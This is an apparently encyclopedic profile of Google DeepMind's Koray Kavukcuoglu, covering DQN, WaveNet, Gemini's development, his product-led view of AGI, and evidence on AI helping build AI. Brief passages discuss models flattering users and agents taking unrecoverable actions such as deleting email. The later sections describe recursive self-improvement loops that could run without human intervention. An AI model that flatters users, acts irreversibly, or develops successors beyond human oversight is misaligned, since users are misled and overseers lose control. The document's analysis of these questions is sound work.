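# Koray Kavukcuoglu on Gemini, the path to AGI and responsible development

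## Who Koray Kavukcuoglu is and what he is responsible for

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish computer scientist who has run the day-to-day work of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since August 2026. He has also been Google's chief AI architect, a company-wide post, since June 2025. The laboratory builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined in 2025 as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

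Three ideas recur in his public statements. He expects AGI to come out of products that people use, he describes AI as already helping to build its successors, and he wants safety work to be part of developing a model from the start. Many researchers hold similar views, but his matter more than most because he oversees the teams that would have to act on them.

### From machine vision to DeepMind

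Kavukcuoglu was an aerospace engineer before he earned a PhD in computer science and worked under Yann LeCun at New York University, according to Albergotti's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (2025). LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that are adjusted during training. The two published together on recognising objects in photographs and on detecting pedestrians. Engineers at the time usually chose which edges, corners and textures a vision program should look for, but LeCun's group wanted the network to learn such features from the pixels.

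He took that interest to DeepMind, a small London start-up when he joined as a researcher in 2012. Google bought the company in 2014 for around $500 million. During the takeover talks, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, sat through more than a dozen presentations in London and then asked to see the code, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript of a conversation that Google hosted in 2026. Kavukcuoglu took him through it file by file. He recalled that he could do this because he reviewed nearly all the code that DeepMind's staff of about 60 wrote.

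In its official biography of Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google credits him with founding DeepMind's deep learning team and highlights two of the team's results, Deep Q-Network and WaveNet. By the time of an early series of its podcast, DeepMind listed him as Director of Research. He later became vice president of research and then chief technology officer.

### Deep Q-Network

Kavukcuoglu was the second author, after Volodymyr Mnih, of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The paper introduced Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600 home console, and reported results on seven of them. DQN learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure shifts it towards those that earn a higher score.

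The program received only the screen image and the score, without the rules or any indication of which pixels were the ball. A neural network took in the last few frames and estimated, for each possible joystick move, how many points the program would go on to collect after making it, with later points counting slightly less than immediate ones. The estimate for move *a* on screen *s* is written Q(s, a). The program usually made the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally moved at random to find tactics it had not tried.

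Training worked by checking each estimate against a slightly better informed one. Suppose the program makes a move, gains *r* points and sees a new screen, *s′*. It can now compute

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the points just earned plus the best estimate available from the new screen, where γ is a discount a little below 1. The training procedure then adjusts the network to bring its original estimate closer to this figure. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, the points arrive only when a brick breaks. The first updates raise the value of the screens just before that moment, and later updates pass the value back to earlier screens. Eventually moving the bat into position scores highly, although the move itself earns nothing.

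Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with this kind of learning were often unstable, partly because consecutive frames look almost the same, and training on them in order biases the network towards recent events. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and their colleagues had the program store its past moves and train on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. In a second paper, published in *Nature* in 2015, they also computed the training targets with a copy of the network that they updated only at intervals, so the targets did not shift every time the network changed.

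In the 2015 paper, DQN played 49 games with the same network design and training settings. It beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them, and on 29 it reached more than three quarters of a professional human games tester's score. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), a replication, describes this as better than human performance on most games. That is somewhat generous, because the 29 include games on which the human tester scored higher.

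The researchers trained a new network for each of the 49 games, and a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. DQN failed almost entirely at a few games, including Montezuma's Revenge, because the player must do many things right before scoring at all. Depth was not the whole explanation for DQN's success. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built some of the assumptions about images implicit in DQN's design into a simple linear method and obtained competitive scores. DQN did establish that one method, given raw input and a score, could learn dozens of different tasks without an engineer redesigning it for each.

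### WaveNet

WaveNet, which DeepMind published in 2016 with Kavukcuoglu among the authors, generates speech. Many systems of the day stitched together fragments of recorded speech, and others drove a synthesiser from a statistical model. WaveNet produced the sound wave itself. Digital audio at the quality the researchers used is a list of 16,000 numbers for every second of sound, and the network generated that list one number at a time, each on the basis of those before it. In symbols, it treated the probability of a whole recording as a product of small predictions:

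p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A single vowel lasts for thousands of samples, so the network has to take account of a long stretch of past sound. The researchers arranged the layers so that each one reached about twice as far back as the layer below, which let a fairly small stack cover several thousand samples. Listeners rated the resulting English and Mandarin speech as more natural than that of Google's best existing systems, and the gap to recorded human speech shrank by more than half. Generating speech was slow, however, because the network could not begin a sample until it had finished the previous one. DeepMind then developed a much faster version, and Google put it into its voice assistant in 2017, an early case of his team's research ending up in a product.

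### How Gemini began

At the start of 2023, Google had two groups building large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Google Brain, in California, had produced the PaLM series, and DeepMind, in London, had its own models. In a conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Dean recalled writing a half-page memo in which he called it silly to divide the company's ideas and computing power between them. Google merged the groups that year under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and their joint model was named Gemini, Latin for "twins". Kavukcuoglu described the change as one of working style. He said that AI research ten years earlier was academic exploration, in which team organisation was not the key element, but that a model on this scale needed "a focused operation" with many researchers working on one problem.

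Training a model like Gemini begins with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of data. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for things like correct answers or working code. Developers increasingly use the trained model as an agent, a system that uses tools over many steps to finish a task instead of only answering a question.

Kavukcuoglu treats the Atari work as a forerunner of all this. Google's *Be in the know of what's next* advertises a podcast episode in which he traces the path from DeepMind's early reinforcement learning research to Gemini. The technical case for the link is fairly good. DQN was an agent in the sense just given, and it improved by trial and error against a score, as Gemini does in its later training. It was also an early test of whether one general method could replace many specialised ones. But the link has a large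 gap, because DQN learned every game from scratch, while Gemini starts each new task with what it learned in pre-training. That stage owes more to work like WaveNet, since Gemini writes text much as WaveNet produced sound, by predicting the next piece from the pieces so far.

### Two promotions

In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appointed Kavukcuoglu to the new post of chief AI architect, with the rank of senior vice president. Albergotti reported that Google's models had by then taken the lead on some important benchmarks, but that its products had not kept pace. In a memo to staff, Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the task of getting models into products with "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency". Kavukcuoglu had already been doing some of this informally, briefing colleagues around the company on the models' upcoming capabilities so that they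 could plan for them. He moved from London to California and remained DeepMind's chief technology officer. He reported to Pichai in the new role and to Hassabis in the old one, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

That arrangement lasted fourteen months. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis handed the daily running of the laboratory to Kavukcuoglu, who became senior vice president of Google DeepMind and remained chief AI architect. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains two messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, sets out the division of work. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini, "Frontier AI research", and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers. (A frontier model is among the most capable at a given time.) Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet,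 Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He also advises Kavukcuoglu on models and research and works with Pichai on what he called "strategic and global AGI matters".

Neither man wrote about who is responsible for the safety teams. Kavukcuoglu most likely is, since the person who runs a laboratory from day to day normally would be. But Pichai didn't include safety in his list of Kavukcuoglu's duties, and Hassabis's remit over AGI strategy could plausibly include it. They also didn't say who makes the final decision if a safety team wants to hold back a model.

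Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and did not inherit Hassabis's title, as DeepMind no longer has a separate chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Three DeepMind engineers said anonymously that the laboratory was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under him. Three engineers are a small sample, but the change in reporting line is on record, and it places the head of DeepMind directly under the executive responsible for Google's products and profits.

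When he took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next large model, had missed several release dates, and senior people were leaving. Kavukcuoglu had appeared with Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals in the 2026 conversation about Gemini's origins. By the day Kavukcuoglu was promoted, Shazeer had gone to OpenAI, and Dean and Vinyals were setting up their own company. Model releases have since regained some speed. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models by the end of November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

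### The public record

Several of his longer conversations took place on Google's own programmes. Hannah Fry, a mathematician who presents the laboratory's podcast, interviewed him for an early series and again for a 47-minute episode, "Gemini and the path to AGI", that Google DeepMind (2026) released on 19 November. Logan Kilpatrick, who hosted the conversation with the other Gemini leaders, works at Google DeepMind. These interviews let Kavukcuoglu explain himself at length, but the host of a company podcast is unlikely to ask hard questions about the company. Quotations from them also need some care, because the transcript of the Kilpatrick conversation includes one joke twice, first under Kavukcuoglu's name and then under Vinyals's.

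Independent journalists have also interviewed him. While he was chief technology officer, he appeared on the podcast Big Technology and discussed Gemini 3 and AGI with the *Financial Times* in Heikkilä's *An interview with Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu*. After the promotion, Jessica Lessin, the founder of a technology news site, questioned him on stage in San Francisco for The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. Another newspaper interview, about AI that helps build better AI, appeared on 29 November 2026.

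The *Financial Times* and The Information charge for access, so much of what Kavukcuoglu told independent interviewers circulates as other outlets' paraphrase, which can change his wording. The News International's short article on the November interview used "recursive self-improvement", "recursive self-enhancement" and "AI betterment" for the same idea, without making clear which of these, if any, was his phrase.

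## Building AGI through products people use

Kavukcuoglu gave his fullest case for building AGI through products in November 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, when he talked to Logan Kilpatrick on Google's podcast *Release Notes*. The episode was called "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI". Wallstreetcn's *How can Gemini turn the tide?* (2025) includes the conversation, but its English is a machine translation back from Chinese, so it is a better guide to his reasoning than to his wording.

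### The argument

He began with benchmarks, the standard tests that laboratories use to compare models. He said researchers write a benchmark around something models can't yet do, and once models can do it, the score no longer helps developers decide what to work on next. His example was GPQA, a set of hard science questions of which few remain unsolved. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu reported that the model scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a version of that test.

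He said that even a new benchmark is an imperfect guide because scores never completely match real progress. He prefers to judge a model by whether scientists, students, lawyers and engineers get value from it, and by how wide a range of work it helps with. In the 2026 conversation among Gemini's leaders, Vinyals called evaluation surprisingly hard, partly because test questions can leak into the training data and partly because users may not agree with what a test measures.

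Kavukcuoglu's argument depends most on his next premise, that people who use a model bring it problems its developers had not thought of, and that the failures show what to work on. His main example was Antigravity, Google's tool for programming with agents. Its team had joined the release process only recently, but he said that its feedback in the last two or three weeks before the launch of Gemini 3 had been crucial. "You don't want to build intelligence in a black box," he told Kilpatrick in 2026, according to The Transcript Desk. He concluded that AGI can be reached only through products and close contact with users.

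The premises are sensible, but they show only that a laboratory learns a lot from its users, not that it couldn't learn the same things another way. DeepMind did not need a consumer product to build AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Kavukcuoglu praised student mathematics and programming contests as a source of hard problems that had improved Gemini. He also said in 2026 that he thinks mostly about what he and his colleagues will use for their own work the next day. Staff can find many failures before any public release, although a few thousand AI engineers will not ask for the same things as the rest of the world.

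Kavukcuoglu has since tied AGI even more closely to products. In *Deepmind*, a German summary of Kavukcuoglu's November 2026 interview on the company podcast, Schock (2026) reports his view that there will never be a benchmark for AGI and that it will show in whether people leave decisions to AI products. By that test, AGI requires products by definition. Google DeepMind's own 2025 definition compares AI with humans on cognitive tasks, so a laboratory could in principle build and recognise AGI before any customer saw it. Willingness to delegate is also a shaky measure of ability, since people can trust an unreliable system or distrust a good one.

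There is also a practical difficulty, because if real-world value is the best measure of progress, outsiders would need some way to assess it. The Gemini 3 announcement names twelve benchmarks, two of which rank models by people's votes. Its figures on use are mostly counts of users, such as 650 million a month for the Gemini app. These show how many people use the products but give little evidence of whether a lawyer's or a student's work got better.

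### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's choice of improvements reflects this argument. Kilpatrick asked Kavukcuoglu how he had set priorities for Gemini 3. Kavukcuoglu first named instruction following, meaning that the model should answer the request the user made. He then named languages other than English, because Google wants to reach users everywhere and learn from them. He conceded that neither looks like the cutting edge of knowledge.

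His other priorities were tool calls and code. In a tool call, a model uses another program, such as a search engine, for part of a job and then works with the result. Kavukcuoglu said this multiplies intelligence, since a model can use existing tools and write new ones. Code mattered to him because software can do almost anything that happens on a laptop. A model that programs well can therefore help people who have ideas but have never learned to program.

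Google put Gemini 3 into Search on the day of its release, which it had not done with earlier versions. It announced the model as "our most powerful agentic and vibe coding model yet". Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting the model write it. On the podcast, Kavukcuoglu was more reserved and said agentic work and coding had a lot of room to improve. Kilpatrick asked why Google had worked steadily on images and sound since the first Gemini but had come later to agents. Kavukcuoglu said the delay was unintentional. Five years earlier, much of the team had been writing research papers, and they understood practical needs better as they got closer to products.

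By early September 2026, Google had moved through Gemini versions 3.5 and 3.6 to 3.7, and Kavukcuoglu returned to *Release Notes*. Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* quotes him at length. He said that after Gemini 3, the company learned what software engineering requires beyond coding. Coding means writing a piece of a program, while software engineering also involves navigating a large existing program, running tests and fixing whatever a change has broken. That takes many steps and tools, so a model that does it well is already working as an agent.

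Kavukcuoglu described the shift as "from a model to an agent" and admitted that "we were sort of walking around it" before addressing it directly. He called software engineering "the most critical domain" because so many other tasks depend on it.

Kilpatrick suggested to Kavukcuoglu that after Gemini 3 reached the frontier, the frontier had moved on to agentic coding. Kavukcuoglu replied that the leader will always change in a competitive field, but accepted the point. He said Google had needed to learn how people work with agents, particularly during the work on 3.5, and that he now felt "very, very, very comfortable" with its understanding. He was speaking to a colleague, however, and the missed release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro suggest that the learning was not smooth.

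In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu said that many of the improvements in 3.6 and 3.7 came from research that went back a year or more and ran in parallel with earlier releases. That research therefore began before the public had Gemini 3. Users may have shown Google which problems mattered most, but the company was already working on some of the solutions.

Later in September, Webtekno's *Google'ın Türk Yapay Zekâ Liderinden Açıklama Geldi* reported his announcement that Gemini 4 was almost ready. The four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, followed in October and November. He attributes part of the speed to AI's growing role in its own development. The overall pace of releases is close to the one he described in 2025, which was a new model every six months and an update about every six weeks.

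### What has stayed the same in the technology

Kavukcuoglu says that the basic methods have changed little. Search Engine Journal reports that he listed deep learning, pre-training, reinforcement learning and optimisation (the procedures that adjust a network's numbers during training), all of which rest on principles similar to those of earlier years. But the setting has changed. A model now has to work out what somebody wants from a vague request and collaborate with them while they change their mind.

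Reinforcement learning needs a measure of success, which gives his product argument some technical support, although he did not make the connection himself. Deep Q-Network could learn Atari games because each game supplied a score. A request to tidy up a messy program has no score, and two engineers may disagree about whether the result is good. Someone has to tell the developers what counts as success, and the people who made the request are an obvious source.

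In the September interview, he declined to discuss new architectures (the basic designs of the networks). In 2025 he had said that large language models would certainly not have the same architecture in twenty years.

### Text, images and video in one model

Kavukcuoglu expects separate models for text and images to merge, which he regards as a return to older work. Around ten years ago, much research on generative models, which produce new data, dealt with images. He mentioned PixelCNN, which generates an image pixel by pixel, much as WaveNet generates sound. Researchers then found they could make faster progress with text. By 2025, he said, researchers working on text and images had arrived at similar ideas about efficiency, and their once very different designs had become compatible.

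He also thinks that language and images teach a model different things. Language contains a great deal of high-level knowledge, while pictures show how things look and fit together. Users can revise a picture through conversation with Nano Banana, Google's image model. Nano Banana Pro, which Google built on Gemini 3 Pro, can turn many complicated documents into a single infographic.

The difficulty in merging text and image generation into one model lies in the output. A network learns by comparing its output with a target, so what it learns depends on the kind of output it produces. Gemini learned mainly from text and code. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million points that must look right and together form one coherent idea. Kavukcuoglu believed that a single model could do all this but said that it needed further innovations. He treated the merger as a hypothesis that experiments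 would settle.

In 2026 Google released Gemini Omni, which takes in several kinds of data and can generate and edit video. Kavukcuoglu considered it a different kind of model from Google's earlier video generator because the company had trained text understanding and video generation together. He was most interested in simulation. If a model can continue a scene correctly, that is evidence it has learned the physics, and an agent could use such a simulation to test a decision before acting. He hoped progress in text would carry over to video and thought the team was seeing signs of it.

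Vinyals was more cautious about how far this had gone. Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with him, reports his view that images and video have not yet had their "GPT moment", a breakthrough like the one that large-scale training brought to text. Omni shows that one model can cover several media, but it is less clear whether video makes such a model more intelligent in general.

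### Scale and new ideas

In May 2025 Kavukcuoglu discussed brute scale and new techniques on Big Technology's *Google DeepMind CTO* (2025). One of the techniques was Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses more computation when answering a question. According to the Gemini 3 announcement, Deep Think raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, from 37.5% to 41.0%, and on GPQA Diamond from 91.9% to 93.8%. The gains are useful but not dramatic, and GPQA Diamond left little room for more.

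By November he was firm in his view, telling Kilpatrick that the biggest risk to Gemini was running out of innovation. He thought it dangerous to believe that scaling up would be enough, and he took the same position with the *Financial Times* after the Gemini 3 launch. *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities*, from telecomlive.in, paraphrases him as saying that nobody in the industry yet has a specific technical formula for AGI.

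In the 2026 conversation, Kavukcuoglu argued that progress doesn't depend only on size. He said that current models are not much bigger than those of three or four years earlier, yet developers keep making them more capable, so existing designs must still have unused capacity. Shazeer added that a capable human learns from about a thousandth of the data a language model needs. Kavukcuoglu wondered whether that comparison was fair, because evolution has in a sense already "pre-trained" people.

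Hassabis also sees missing pieces. Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, quotes him as saying that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, "has not been cracked yet". Kavukcuoglu's position is less specific and harder to test, because he has not said which gap, if any, familiar methods cannot close. If the fundamentals have barely changed, as he said in September 2026, the innovation he has in mind must so far have been largely improvements to those methods.

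### Usefulness and generality

A company that learns from its customers may end up building what they pay for, which might not be general intelligence. Kavukcuoglu's role as chief AI architect is commercial as well as scientific.

His best answer is that Google's users want help with so many things, including research, homework, legal cases and email, that a model serving all of them has to be fairly general. Few companies can push their models to be general across so many uses. OODA Loop's *Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu* points out that Google owns everything from the chips to the data centres and can release a model straight to a huge customer base. His emphasis on software engineering fits this answer if code really is a way into most digital work. When Kilpatrick offered him a magic wand in September 2026, he said "I would just make them more intelligent" rather than asking for a product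 feature, because models would then do everything better.

But demand and progress are both uneven. Kilpatrick himself argues, in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, that coding already feels like a narrow superintelligence. He expects "jagged" superintelligence in fields such as mathematics, finance and science well before AGI. These fields have wealthy customers or answers that are relatively easy to check. In Z Finance's Chinese-language interview, Vinyals said that the later stages of training should not aim to produce a champion in mathematics or coding. He cared more about whether a model can learn new rules, adapt to new surroundings and improve with experience. A laboratory that let sales guide its research could easily neglect those abilities, because customers are usually happy with a model that does the task at hand.

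Users can also reward the wrong behavior, such as flattery, which people often like. When Google announced Gemini 3, it promised that the model would tell users "what you need to hear, not just what you want to hear". To keep that promise, the developers have to override some user feedback.

Kavukcuoglu's own remarks suggest that products are not enough. In 2025 he said the Gemini project might be too constrained to explore certain ideas, so Google DeepMind and Google Research had to explore more widely outside it. That seems a better position than the claim that products are the only way, but it may be getting harder to maintain. According to Schock, DeepMind is now moving from separate teams for projects like AlphaFold and nuclear fusion to one general approach to science and products.

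### Who meets the failures first

If real use reveals failures that tests miss, some users must run into those failures. Kavukcuoglu was open about this in 2025. He called benchmarks a first step, described users' reactions as the real test, and said that Gemini 3 was not perfect.

Trusted testers and Google's own product teams try a model before the public does, and the developers check safety alongside capability. Google also staged the launch of Gemini 3. It gave Deep Think to safety testers before subscribers, and limited an agent that could organise an inbox or book local services to subscribers on its most expensive plan. But the main model went to everyone in the Gemini app on the first day, although Google labelled it a preview.

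Learning this way is riskier with agents. A user can ignore a bad answer, but may not be able to recover an email the agent deleted or cancel a booking it made. Google said that its agent would act under the user's "control and guidance", which helps only if the user notices a mistake in time.

Gemini 3 is an example of this process. Google marketed it as its most powerful agentic model yet, but ten months later Kavukcuoglu said the company had still had a lot to learn about agents at the time. He says Google has since learned it and that its later models are better as a result. Until those models came out, people using Gemini 3 as an agent were working with the shortcomings that Google was learning from.

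## When AGI might arrive, and AI that helps to build AI

In the 2026 conversation among Gemini's leaders, when Kilpatrick asked for predictions about the following year, Kavukcuoglu said that Gemini models would be helping to improve Gemini. He did not give a date for AGI, and press accounts of his two November 2026 interviews do not include one. He may have given one in The Information's paywalled interview, which the publication advertises as covering when autonomous systems will arrive.

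The News International reported that Kavukcuoglu called AGI the laboratory's long-term goal, and added that its definition remains unsettled. His own test for AGI is whether people leave decisions to AI products. This makes a date hard to give, because people will probably hand over decisions gradually, and some kinds long before others.

Hassabis is more willing to name a year, and estimates about 2030. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, an interviewer asked whether AGI would come before or after that year. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had published a paper on AGI safety that called AGI plausible by 2030. The newsletter Import AI (2025) covered it under the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030", which is a stronger claim than the paper's.

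Hassabis says the abilities AI still lacks include continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. Kavukcuoglu may agree about continual learning, but the evidence is weak. In a remark that The Transcript Desk attributes to him, the speaker is disappointed by slow progress on continual learning and on less rigid, "more organic" network designs. That speaker may have been Dean, since Kavukcuoglu later described a more flexible design as Dean's long-standing vision. In another remark attributed to Kavukcuoglu, the speaker looks forward to a model that improves through experience by adding to a store of knowledge, without changing the network itself. The speaker said this already worked in some examples, but not yet well enough for everyone to switch it on.

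If AGI depends on unsolved research problems, any predicted date for it includes a guess about how quickly researchers will solve them. AI that speeds up research could make AGI arrive sooner, so Kavukcuoglu's remarks about self-improvement are the closest he comes to a view on timing.

### Three meanings of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build the next generation. People use the term for processes that involve very different amounts of human work.

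In its most modest form, AI that helps to build AI assists researchers. An engineer asks a model to write part of a training program, find a bug or produce training data. This can make the work much faster, but the engineer still has to check each result and decide what to do next.

A laboratory can also give agents some computing power and let them run experiments. Dean said that Gemini research relies on many small trials, and that people present and combine the promising results. An agent can do much of this work. It might change the training procedure, train a small model with the change, compare its score with an unchanged model's and use the result to choose the next trial. Researchers still set the goal and decide which findings go into the large model, but they don't have to approve every trial, so the agent can test ideas that nobody would have had time for.

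In the extreme case, a full self-improvement loop, AI would develop successive models without human intervention. It would choose the direction of research, build its successor and judge whether the successor was better. No laboratory is known to have reached this stage.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a real but limited case of self-improvement, in which people choose the problem and the measure of success. A researcher supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini models write variations, and the system keeps the best as starting points for further attempts. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster and cut Gemini's overall training time by about 1%.

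### What Kavukcuoglu has said about it

The 2026 conversation took place in May, around Google's developer conference. Kavukcuoglu said that "something that might be happening in a year's time is self-learning". Kilpatrick asked whether he meant continual learning, and he answered that the two were related. But he went on to describe AI doing research. He said his team already used models to write code for its own work and would gradually rely on them more. Eventually, "at least at the experimental level", the models would improve components of Gemini. He predicted that by the next year the team would be on that path and probably talking about results.

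He was therefore saying that AI assistance already existed and that agent-run experiments were still to come. He did not predict the full loop within a year, although "self-learning in a year" could suggest this out of context. Dean expected models and agents to generate significant parts of future models, but under researchers' guidance.

By 19 November, Kavukcuoglu had told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next generations of Gemini and were using it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. It also reports him saying that the laboratory was still far from the full loop. Faisal instead described the agents' share as part of the computing power used to train the next generation. Radar Digital's version is more plausible, because letting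 agents run small trials is a much smaller step than giving them part of the main training run.

The *Financial Times* interview followed on 29 November. Radar Digital reported that Kavukcuoglu attributed Gemini's recent gains in capability and faster releases to advances in RSI. Faisal, who gives a fuller account, points out that the interview does not quote him using the words "recursive self-improvement", which are the newspaper's summary. The interview also gives no figure for the effect. Some people claimed on social media that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal cites a check of eight viral claims against the newspaper's text, which supported only three.

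The interview may describe the most modest kind of self-improvement of the three statements, although it sounds the boldest. Faisal's examples of RSI are AI helping researchers to design networks, tune settings, generate data and debug. All of that could happen without an agent choosing any experiments. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would never completely give up human oversight, so he was not announcing the full loop.

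### Whether self-improvement explains Gemini 4

Google has not disclosed what share of its computing power the agents control or how much of the recent improvement came from automated research. The best published check on Kavukcuoglu's claim is *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on the first Gemini 4 model. It reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development), and that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

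These findings are hard to reconcile with RSI being a major cause of Gemini's progress. Timing might explain part of the difference, since Google published the report in October and the three other Gemini 4 models came out after Argon. But the *Financial Times* interview appeared less than seven weeks after Argon's release, which is a short time for AI's effect on research to go from insignificant to major.

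The two claims may also concern different things, because "end-to-end" covers the whole path from an idea to a finished model. AI could speed up coding and testing, and so help Google release models more often, without making that path much shorter. The four Gemini 4 releases are also a poor measure of research speed, because they are variants of one family that balance speed and depth differently. One research advance can lead to several products, since developers can make a smaller model by distillation, which transfers what a large "teacher" model has learned to a small "student". Vinyals said in the 2026 conversation that Google had repeatedly put the abilities of its larger Pro models into the smaller Flash ones.

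That explanation accounts for the faster releases but not for the gains in capability. If AI was a major reason the models improved more quickly, it must have sped up research as a whole, or at least improved its results.

Google's figures on code show mainly that AI assists engineers. The News International took several of them from the safety report. AI produces more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But around 88% of changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the 91% and 88% figures describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of changes involved AI heavily and also needed repeated human input. Writing code is also only part of research, which includes deciding which experiments are worth running.

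Gemini's progress may have other causes. If Gemini 4 drew heavily on research that began a year or more earlier, as versions 3.6 and 3.7 did, much of that work started when AI could contribute less. More computing power probably helped too, since Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

Incentives may have shaped both of Google's accounts. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes critical capability levels for machine learning research, so a finding of little acceleration in a safety report is convenient for Google. Kavukcuoglu spoke to the newspaper while investors were worried about Alphabet's spending, which gave him a reason to emphasise progress. The safety report still deserves more weight, because it is a formal assessment with a definite conclusion, while his claim is known mainly through paraphrase and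 includes no number. AI very probably helped to build Gemini 4, but there is little public evidence that it was a major cause of the improvement.

### Why faster parts do not make the whole equally fast

A simple calculation shows how AI can transform some research tasks and have a much smaller effect on the total. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI takes over half of the research work and does it ten times faster, while the rest stays the same. A project of 100 days then needs 50 days for the unchanged half and 5 for the automated half. The overall speed-up is

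1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. In general, if AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

AlphaEvolve had only a modest effect on Gemini's training because of Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. AlphaEvolve made one part of the training run 23% faster, which cut the time for that part by about 19%. Total training time fell by 1%, so that part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total.

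Shazeer gave a more extreme example in the 2026 conversation, saying that an agent whose task takes 30 days currently spends 29.5 of them waiting for its tools. An infinitely fast model would shorten that task by less than 2%. Dean agreed that tools would become the bottleneck, because people had designed them to work at human speed. Engineers can build faster tools, and once they remove that delay, a faster model becomes much more valuable.

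The formula assumes that the amount of work stays fixed. But agents may run many experiments that researchers would have skipped, and the laboratory may have a better model on the same date as a result. Kavukcuoglu's claim about capability could therefore be partly right even if the schedule changed little.

### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

There is more public evidence about self-improvement at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Google has given no comparable number.

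An outside assessment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, followed in November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

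The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI may master sooner than messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

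Anthropic's and METR's estimates are also less consistent than they seem. By the formula above, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's central figures imply a speed-up from AI of around 1.8 times. If both are roughly right, much of the benefit must come from AI helping with work that people still lead, or from extra experiments that the formula leaves out. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research, and the same would be true of the share of computing power that Google's agents control.

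Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

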